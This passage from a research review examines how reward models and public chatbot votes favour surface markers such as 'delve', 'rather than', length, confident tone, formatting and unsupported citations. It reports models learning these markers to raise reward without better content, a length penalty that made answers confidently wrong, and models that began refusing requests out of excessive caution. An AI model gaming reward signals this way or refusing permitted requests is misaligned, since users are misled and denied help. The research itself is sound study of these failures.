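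GPT-4o also used the same rewriting instructions to produce the counterexamples and the test pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognising how GPT-4o adds jargon, and might disappear with jargon from another source. The tests covered only single questions in English, and the researchers didn't train a policy against the original or the repaired reward models.

### Which stage of training adds "delve"

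Individual words are easier to track through training than vagueness because they can be counted. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, like "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often in abstracts than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

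One possible explanation is that ChatGPT picked up words like "delve" during pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Juzek and Ward couldn't see its training data, so they checked scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, which were probably part of it. All 21 words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English. This counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in Nigeria, although the samples for most varieties contained only about a million words.

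Comparing a model before and after its later training gives stronger evidence that pretraining isn't the whole cause. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to continue. The base version had only been through pretraining, while the Instruct version had also learned from example answers and preferences. "Underscore" was 29 times as common in the Instruct version's text, and "nuanced" was 84 times as common. The second figure is imprecise because the base version used "nuanced" only about once in two million words, but the Instruct version used it around a hundred times. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so something in the later training must have caused the difference.

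The researchers suspected that the preference stage was responsible, so they tested whether people prefer these words. In their first test, they had ChatGPT write abstracts with and without the words, and 201 participants in India showed no clear preference overall. Participants did dislike abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may also have made the abstracts worse.

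In their second attempt, Juzek and Ward relied on natural variation in word choice. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each abstract from the same keywords, then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. In the 4,039 ratings they kept, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

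A preference of 52.4% seems too weak to explain the rise in these words. With β = 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the word-heavy version by about 2.6, well short of 29 or 84, and that factor covers a whole group of words at once. "Nuanced" fits this explanation especially badly, because participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. Raters a few years earlier may have liked the word more. A smaller β or several rounds of training could also have amplified a weak preference much further. Or the words may have come partly from the example answers, a possibility Juzek and Ward largely set aside because nobody had shown that training on example answers causes overuse.

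### The spread of "rather than"

Readers complain at least as much about phrases as about words, especially phrases that reject one idea to assert another. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found "rather than" seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. Two of the researchers judged individual uses without knowing the year. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, although they seldom agreed on which ones.

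The phrase can honestly correct something the reader might otherwise believe, but it becomes a marker when nobody believed the claim it rejects. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, examined the equivalent Mandarin construction, "not X, but Y", in the answers of five commercial models. Of 307 uses, 1.3% were wrong and 52.8% were correct but unneeded, for instance because nothing in the conversation had suggested X. A Claude model did most of this labelling, and the researchers audited its work. By the same criteria, a third of a small sample of human uses were also unneeded.

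Peng and colleagues also tested reward models by changing "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". Both versions reject X and assert Y, so little changes except the order. Three of the five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" in 68–77% of untied comparisons, even when the correction was unneeded. A fourth leaned weakly the same way, and the fifth preferred the reverse. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, tended to prefer answers that kept "not X" over answers that only stated Y. Its preference was just as strong when there was nothing to correct.

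English preference data shows the same tendency. Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed four public datasets, adjusting for length because longer answers win more often. In these datasets, people rewarded the phrase "rather than" more than model judges did. It raised an answer's odds of winning by 37% and 24% in the two datasets with human ratings, by 9% with GPT-4o as the judge, and not at all with GPT-4.

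Those answers differed in many other ways, so the researchers also tested four open reward models on single sentences. The models scored each sentence as written, with the "rather than" clause deleted, and with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. The original scored higher than the shortened sentence in 76–89% of cases, but higher than the neutral replacement in only 67–71%. Much of the apparent preference for the contrast was therefore a preference for longer sentences. The rest could be due to the contrast or to the clause's subject matter.

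It is much less clear whether training on such preferences spreads the phrase. Tülu 3 8B is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of its later training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each copy write papers from the titles and abstracts of real 2026 papers. "Rather than" appeared 0.44 times per 1,000 words after training on example answers, 0.22 after preference training and 0.21 at the end. The preference data would lead us to expect a rise, but the model used the phrase so seldom that the fall may mean little. Peng and colleagues report that in open models, training on examples and preference training both tended to make the Mandarin construction more common.

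The cause is no simpler to identify in commercial models. On 2019 topics, GPT-4o used "rather than" about as often as the human authors had, 0.08 times per 1,000 words, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times. GPT-4o also had preference training, so preference training in general can't be the cause. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that companies have changed what they reward, and that a sentence rejecting a stronger claim looks careful and honest to a rater who reads one answer at a time. Such a rater would rarely notice how tiresome these sentences become when a paper repeats them dozens of times. A public dataset provides some support for this explanation. Its creators randomly told older models to be, among other things, helpful or honest, and the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15%.

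Pretraining could still contribute. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, points to the large amount of advertising and motivational writing on the web, where lines like "This is not a course. It is a journey" are standard. He compared three Claude models with human writing in the same genres. The models used emphatic corrections about twice as often as human orators, but only a fifth as often as people answering questions informally online. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres he tested. If the differences are real, the models have learned where emphatic corrections are supposed to impress people, and they could have learned that from the web. Boggia thinks preference training is probably decisive, but says this is an inference because he had no base model to compare.

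### Goblins and imitation

Habits can also travel between models, which makes stages of training harder to compare. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company could inspect its own rewards and data. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward was on average higher for answers mentioning goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problems.

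The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of the word "goblin". During training, the word also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some model-written answers then became training examples for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It had retired the Nerdy personality by then, yet GPT-5.5 used the word even more than its predecessor.

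The goblins show how a habit can begin with a reward and reach the next model through imitation. They are not a case of display, because mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer look carefully analysed. Someone who compared GPT-5.5 before and after training on examples might have blamed the examples, without seeing that goblins appeared in those examples because of an earlier reward.

Developers can also give a model another company's style by training it on that company's model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the imitators' answers highly, but the imitators had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style and much less of its factual accuracy. A model can therefore learn to look knowledgeable without any preference training of its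 own, which makes imitation a serious alternative explanation for a particular model's habits. It is less convincing as an explanation of where those habits began, because the copied model must have got them from somewhere.

### Rewarding confident verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, measured a model's style and its judgement in the same experiment. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, hoping that rewarding good arguments would also improve its moral judgements. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair in both orders and judged which answer was better argued. Answers that did well got higher rewards, with a penalty for being longer than the others.

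The judge seemed adequate when tested on arguments written by people. For about two thirds of pairs, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, and it agreed with human ratings on 78.5% of those pairs.

Even so, the reward favoured a particular way of writing. Of the style features that changed consistently during training, words of obligation like "must" and "should" had the strongest link with reward. They became much more common between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas, although about three quarters of the increase went along with longer answers. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. The answers gave more instructions and fewer reasons and concessions. Bullet points also became more common, even though the reward slightly disfavoured them.

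The trained model was more decisive on new problems. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. This is a real improvement, since a moral judgement shouldn't depend on which option comes first. The share of hedged, indirect replies to people asking for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The model's judgement did not improve. When it heard each person's version of a dispute, it sided with the teller both times about as often as before (44% of cases, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the assumptions built into a user's question slightly more often. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, which is usually the one the user supplied.

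The experiment used one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once, although two variants of the training showed the same pattern. Because the model judged its own answers, the experiment can't show that human raters would have rewarded the same style. The researchers also didn't vary "must" while keeping the argument the same, so obligation words may have been rewarded partly because they appeared in answers that argued better in other ways.

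There is good evidence that graders favour some markers, particularly lists and corrective phrases, when the content is nearly fixed. The reward models were roughly neutral on jargon, so this doesn't apply to every marker people complain about. The evidence that training makes favoured markers more common is moderate overall. It is strong for OpenAI's goblins and for the self-judging model, but contradictory for open models examined stage by stage. Only the moral-dilemma experiment tests whether content improves as the markers become more common, and a three-point fall in one small model's accuracy on fables is weak evidence that it doesn't.

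## Length: what happened when training penalised long answers

Length is easier to measure than any other marker, and developers have been trying to correct for it for years. A longer answer often contains more information, but a model can also lengthen an answer by repeating itself or adding qualifications. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from length. They trained Llama models with seven billion parameters on three datasets covering general questions, technical questions and conversation. The average answer to the general questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

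The researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. Improvement at similar length made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on general questions, 27% on conversation and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original model's. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers much closer to their original length, the figure was 15%.

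Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

OpenAI models acting as judges preferred answers from the model trained only on length to the original model's 56% of the time on general questions and 64% on conversation. Ordinary preference training scored 58% and 63%, so its reward model seemed to add almost nothing to a reward for length alone. But the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% and 52% of the time, although those answers were longer still. Training on length must therefore have changed something else. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

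Three years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had found a smaller role for length in human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. With length controlled for, people still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than without the control. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only on example summaries. Some of that third may have been real improvement, since the feedback-trained model's summaries scored particularly well on coverage of the post, and covering more usually takes more words.

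The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, which left little room for padding. Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labellers and kept checking that the labellers' choices agreed with their own. In the later study, the reward model for general questions predicted people's choices correctly only 61.5% of the time, so it may have learned little besides length. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reward model for conversation was right 80% of the time on its automatically generated comparisons, and most of its gain still came from length.

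In a more recent experiment, described in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model against a public reward model, with nothing to discourage long answers. Its answers grew from an average of 194 words to 710, and within 60 training steps it was writing up to the maximum length allowed. Its average score from a GPT-4 judge rose from 3.59 to 3.99 out of 5, even though the judge's instructions mentioned conciseness, while human ratings fell from 3.21 to 2.55.

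The human raters were four of the researchers, who were also testing a reward model of their own. They didn't see the models' names, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. Some of the averages they report are also arithmetically inconsistent. Still, they rated the long answers below the original model's on all three datasets tested, so people probably did dislike the change, even though the model judge approved of it.

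### A penalty with a side effect

An obvious remedy is to charge the model for every token. Lamparth and colleagues did this by changing the reward to:

R − λ · (tokens / 100)

R is the reward model's score and λ sets the size of the length penalty. When λ is 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another has to score 4 points higher to end up with the same reward after the penalty.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They trained the model four times at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8), using different random seeds and 600 steps per run.

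The models then took two knowledge tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. TriviaQA has trivia questions without answer options, and here the models also had to state how likely their answers were to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
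| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the most heavily penalised models gave many more wrong answers to trivia questions while sounding slightly surer of them. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. MMLU scores didn't change, so a developer who checked only that exam would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, where a repair makes training rely less on one marker but then favour another more strongly.

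Without the penalty, training left the model's confidence and accuracy unchanged. Everything else about the training was the same, so the penalty must have caused the damage. The result without the penalty also counts against the idea that preference training always makes a model overconfident. However, the test was fairly mild, because training lasted only 600 steps and the model could write at most 256 tokens during it.

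Answers had also hardly grown longer without the penalty, so there was little length bias to correct. Setting λ to 4 brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance with four runs. The clear damage came at λ = 8, where answers were about 11% shorter than before this training. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence against pushing answers below their original length than against reversing an increase.

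### Why confidence might replace length

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging. A model that is unsure of an answer tends to add qualifications, which use tokens. Dropping them reduces the penalty, and the reward model may also score the answer higher without them.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for that preference. It tested five reward models, including the one used in the penalty experiment. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

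This explains why a model might sound surer, but it explains the lost accuracy less well, because sounding confident doesn't make a trivia answer wrong. Stated confidence also rose by only four percentage points, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may have damaged the model's free-form answers in some other way, and the researchers didn't check whether it had started refusing more questions. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

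Other experiments suggest that models penalised for length may replace it with something other than confidence. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of penalty on three other models with a different reward model. Late in training, those models began refusing requests out of excessive caution, which is closer to the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples and didn't compare how often the unpenalised models refused. If the pattern is real, a developer can't assume that adding a second penalty for confidence would solve the problem.

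### Removed or relocated?

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, to see whether longer answers still get higher scores and whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones. These checks can't reveal whether training will shift the model toward another marker, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of a long answer and 0.2 to the score of a confident one. A repair subtracts the 0.2 for length. The developers test it on a set that contains every combination of long, short, confident and hedged answers. Long and short answers now score the same and the bonus for confidence is unchanged, so the repair appears to have removed only the length bias.

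We now train two policies with the reward model. Policy A starts with the four combinations in equal shares. Policy B gives long, hedged answers when it is unsure and short, confident ones when it is sure, and each kind makes up half of its answers. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4.

| Policy | Long answers after training: original reward → repaired reward | Confident answers after training: original reward → repaired reward |
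|---|---|---|
| A: length and confidence unrelated | 88% → 50% | 88% → 88% |
| B: long answers hedged, short ones confident | 50% → 12% | 50% → 88% |

For policy A, the repair only removes the push towards length. Under policy B, every answer used to earn exactly one of the two bonuses, so they cancelled out. Without the length bonus, nothing offsets the confidence bonus, and confident answers rise from 50% to 88%. Yet the test set and all its scores are the same for both policies, because the set contains no information about how each policy combines length and confidence.

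Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They construct four starting policies for which every test on a fixed set gives identical results, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Yet the same repair affects each policy differently. One improves with no side effects, and another improves but shows more of a different marker. A third shows more of a different marker without improving. The fourth gets worse although no other marker changes, which the researchers call overcorrection. This can happen when the policy's longer answers tend to be more correct, because discouraging length then discourages correctness too.

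To tell the four outcomes apart, a developer can train the same starting policy once with the original reward and once with the repaired one, then compare the answers for quality and for other markers. A version that needs less compute is to use each reward model to pick the best of many answers from the same policy. The researchers prove that this kind of comparison works for any marker the developer measures, given a sound measure of quality. They recommend trying at least two starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. An unmeasured marker could still increase unnoticed, and developers often lack a sound measure of quality.

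Reducing the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length across a whole collection of answers doesn't necessarily reduce it among answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating how scores vary with length and subtracting the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation across the whole collection fell from 0.316 to 0.037. They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

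The two correlations can differ because some questions get longer answers than others. The repair was fitted to the whole collection, but choosing an answer means comparing only answers to the same question. The effects were modest. In a comparison adjusted for length, the repair made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and had developed a competing repair, which did better than Huang's in the length-adjusted comparison for four reward models and worse for the fifth.

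### Thirty repairs and the opposite error

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases like these, many of them aimed at length. None reported enough evidence to show that its method removed a bias without strengthening another or making answers worse.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
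| Quality improved, but too few other markers were measured | 12 |
| No measurement of quality that isolated the repair's effect | 13 |

Twelve of the works found improvements, so these numbers don't mean that all 30 repairs failed. A developer might reasonably accept slightly more confident answers if they were also better. For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of a fall comes from the reviewers' own experiments. The survey's most useful finding is probably that none of the 30 works measured confidence after training, although confidence seems to be one of the markers a length repair is most likely to affect.

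Some fixes overcorrect because length was a large part of what the reward model had learned. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On general questions, this removed most of the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On conversation, accuracy fell by about seven points, while the correlation hardly changed.

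Newer reward models can also penalise long answers too heavily. Fein and colleagues tested this with primary-school mathematics problems, where an answer can become much longer and still be correct. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length and a wordy version of the correct one. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. An unbiased reward model should score the wordy version above the wrong solution as often as it does the original.

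An older reward model did little better than chance on the ordinary solutions but usually picked the correct solution when that one was wordy. Several newer reward models made the opposite error, too often preferring a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently went too far. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since rewriting a solution at almost three times the length could add clutter or mistakes. But a tedious correct solution still helps a student with homework more than a short wrong one.

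Overcorrection matters most when a question needs a long answer. In experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues describe, two repairs reduced the link between reward and length. One balanced the training data, and the other split the reward model's score into a part for length and a part for everything else. Both more than doubled the reward models' failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. After training with the balanced data, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before any reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o as the judge, these answers won 25% of comparisons with the unrepaired policy's answers and lost 45%.

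Bu and colleagues had better results when they let the importance of length depend on the prompt. GPT-4o rated that policy's answers better in 37% of comparisons and the unrepaired policy's better in 28%, and the answers were still somewhat shorter. This comes from a single training run, but the approach makes sense, because a flat penalty per token would lower the reward for the sentence with the monthly accident rates in the cycle lane feedback as much as for a sentence of padding of the same length.

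There is strong evidence that preference training has often made answers longer. An older reward model rewarded length for its own sake, but several newer ones penalise wordiness. The evidence that content fails to keep pace with length is mixed. People preferred the trained summaries even when length was accounted for, but they rated the 710-word answers lower than the much shorter ones the same model wrote before training.

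## Public votes: how formatting moves chatbot rankings

AI companies also enter their models in a public vote. The best-known voting site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or calls a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter hadn't yet seen the names.

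The site turns votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, but gives each chatbot one score for all of its answers. A chatbot with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote between them, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes. As with reward models, the formula doesn't account for why people voted as they did, so a chatbot can rise in the ranking by being right more often or by being nicer to read.

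In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, came near the top of the ranking, which some people thought was odd. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

### Adding style to the formula

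LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, responded with a method called *style control*. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the ranking formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots. The z terms describe how their answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients weight each difference. Each z starts as a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B), which the researchers then standardise. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a relative difference of 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from the same votes. A chatbot's adjusted score is then an estimate of how it would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting.

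| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

The chances of winning are for a matchup between two equally strong chatbots. One standard deviation of extra length is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, and the formatting features are worth about 3 to 5 points each. Lists seem more than three times as important when the regression leaves out length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

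The adjustment changed some ranks considerably:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first. Style didn't explain everything, since the leader stayed in first place. GPT-4o-mini lost more places when the rankings were adjusted for formatting than for length, although length has by far the largest coefficient. How far a chatbot moves depends on how unusual its style is and how much voters care about style.

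Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that used the same method. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings with and without the adjustment.

Voters on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, show a slightly different pattern. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of their votes. With only formatting in the regression, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 19%. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th of 116 chatbots and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When the regression also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold text dropped to 11%, and the figure for lists dropped from about 7% to 2%, which was too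 small to distinguish from chance. Variety of vocabulary had a larger effect than either, at 17%.

In the votes that Huang and colleagues collected, by contrast, lists had one of the largest coefficients. Longer answers usually have more of every kind of formatting, so small changes in the data or the method can shift the estimated effect from one feature to another. It is safer to say that voters prefer long, formatted answers than to say which part of the formatting they like.

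### Are voters wrong to like formatting?

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to its formula, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In battles that interrupted an ordinary chat, voters had favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The new terms subtract these preferences. Subtracting the preference for the left is uncontroversial.

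Formatting is different because it is part of what the reader gets. Someone who asks how to replace a bicycle tyre will probably follow the instructions while working, and numbered steps make it easier to find their place again. The voter wrote the question and knows what the answer is for, so they can often judge its usefulness better than a researcher can. If two chatbots know the same things about tyres, the one that explains them more clearly is better, and a preference ranking that leaves out readability leaves out something people reasonably want.

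Style control can also penalize a chatbot for better content. Suppose voters ignore length and choose whichever answer covers more of the question. Those answers tend to be longer, so the regression gives length a positive coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.249 and one chatbot's more thorough answers are typically one standard deviation longer than another's, style control takes 43 points off the first chatbot's lead.

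Giving each chatbot its own strength term doesn't solve this. The length coefficient then comes largely from comparing a chatbot's longer answers with its own shorter ones, but a chatbot may write more when it has more to contribute. In that case, the regression overestimates how much voters like length for its own sake. If chatbots instead pad their answers when they don't know much, their longer answers are worse, and the regression underestimates the effect. LMSYS acknowledged the problem from the start, giving the example of step-by-step explanations, which make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

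If formatting only distracted voters, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side. The finding is a serious point in the voters' favour, but benchmarks are an imperfect standard for judging these votes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth of ten in the human vote, and most visitors presumably weren't asking competition questions.

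There are also reasons to doubt the voters' judgment. Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* that people judging deliberately flawed answers rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that the association with bold text was much smaller when people voted after several turns of conversation, while the association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. Bold text may matter most to people who decide quickly. But users chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have been different kinds of people asking different questions.

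An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some voters an answer with lists and bold text and others the same answer in plain paragraphs. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Researchers would still have to find out whether the formatting had helped people understand the answer.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a better test than bold text of whether voters reward the appearance of work, because researchers can check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected around 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that can search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

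This preference is much harder to defend than a preference for numbered steps. A citation is useful because it lets the reader check a claim, and one that leads to an irrelevant page gives the reader false confidence instead. Voters probably don't open many of the links, so supporting and irrelevant citations look the same to them. The votes are observational, though. An answer with many citations may also cover more ground, and some voters may have liked it for that.

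In August 2025 Arena reported that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It went back to using the plain Bradley–Terry formula by default for its search ranking while it studied the difference.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers also began to optimize models for these votes. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The score came from a version that Meta's announcement called an experimental chat version, which people could not download. That version wrote long, enthusiastic answers with many emojis, while the released model was much terser. When LMArena tested the released model a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

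Meta responded that it experimented with many custom variants and had optimised this one for chat. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said it had expected companies to read its policy differently and that Meta should have stated more plainly that the experimental version was tuned for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles and changed its policies.

The experimental Maverick's popularity held up in a sample ranking that LMArena later published in *Arena-Rank*, the release of its ranking code. The model was only 11 points behind ChatGPT-4o, a gap at which ChatGPT-4o would win about 52% of their battles.

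Voters may have liked the experimental Maverick partly for its tone. In the same month as the release, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and to the tone of an answer, which a Gemini model classified from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative and almost zero, so the emojis, which attracted the most mockery, probably didn't win the votes. Length had a far larger coefficient than any tone.

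The adjustment has the same weakness here, since friendly answers may also have been better. Meta also hasn't shown what it changed between the two versions. The gap between 2nd and 32nd place shows that a company can tune a model to do much better in the vote, but not that the two versions had the same knowledge.

### Picking the winner from many variants

A company can also make a marker more common without training on votes, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the most popular one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The researchers argued that choosing the best of many variants inflates scores.

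Some of the inflation is luck. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a chatbot's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tests ten equally good variants, the one with the highest score will on average look about 17 points better than it is.

LMArena rejected the criticism. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* quotes its reply that a company doesn't treat others unfairly by submitting more tests. LMArena also said that developers can't choose which score to disclose, because the public leaderboard lists only the released model's score.

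The rules have since become stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that offers early access on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several variants, but scores from anonymous testing count as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

Fresh votes correct for luck, because a lucky variant's score will fall once new people vote on it, but they don't correct for voters' tastes. Suppose two variants give equally accurate answers and voters prefer the one that uses more bold text. The company releases that one, and the new voters like it just as much. Its score accurately reflects what voters prefer, but the company has selected for bold text, perhaps without intending to.

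### Training on the votes

Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each spend up to six days training a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. Visitors to a voting site then compared the chatbots' answers, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that weren't ties. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, served as a fixed comparison in both rounds of voting.

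Eight of the ten chatbots gained on NVIDIA's in the second round, even after adjusting for length and formatting. The median gain was 28 points. Their results on ability benchmarks hardly changed, with a median improvement of 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot. Gains with voters had a slightly negative correlation with gains on benchmarks (−0.19).

The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gained the most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. A 61-token answer is about the length of a short paragraph, so voters may have been right to want more. The researchers say some agents encouraged longer answers, but length can't be the whole explanation if the style adjustment works even roughly.

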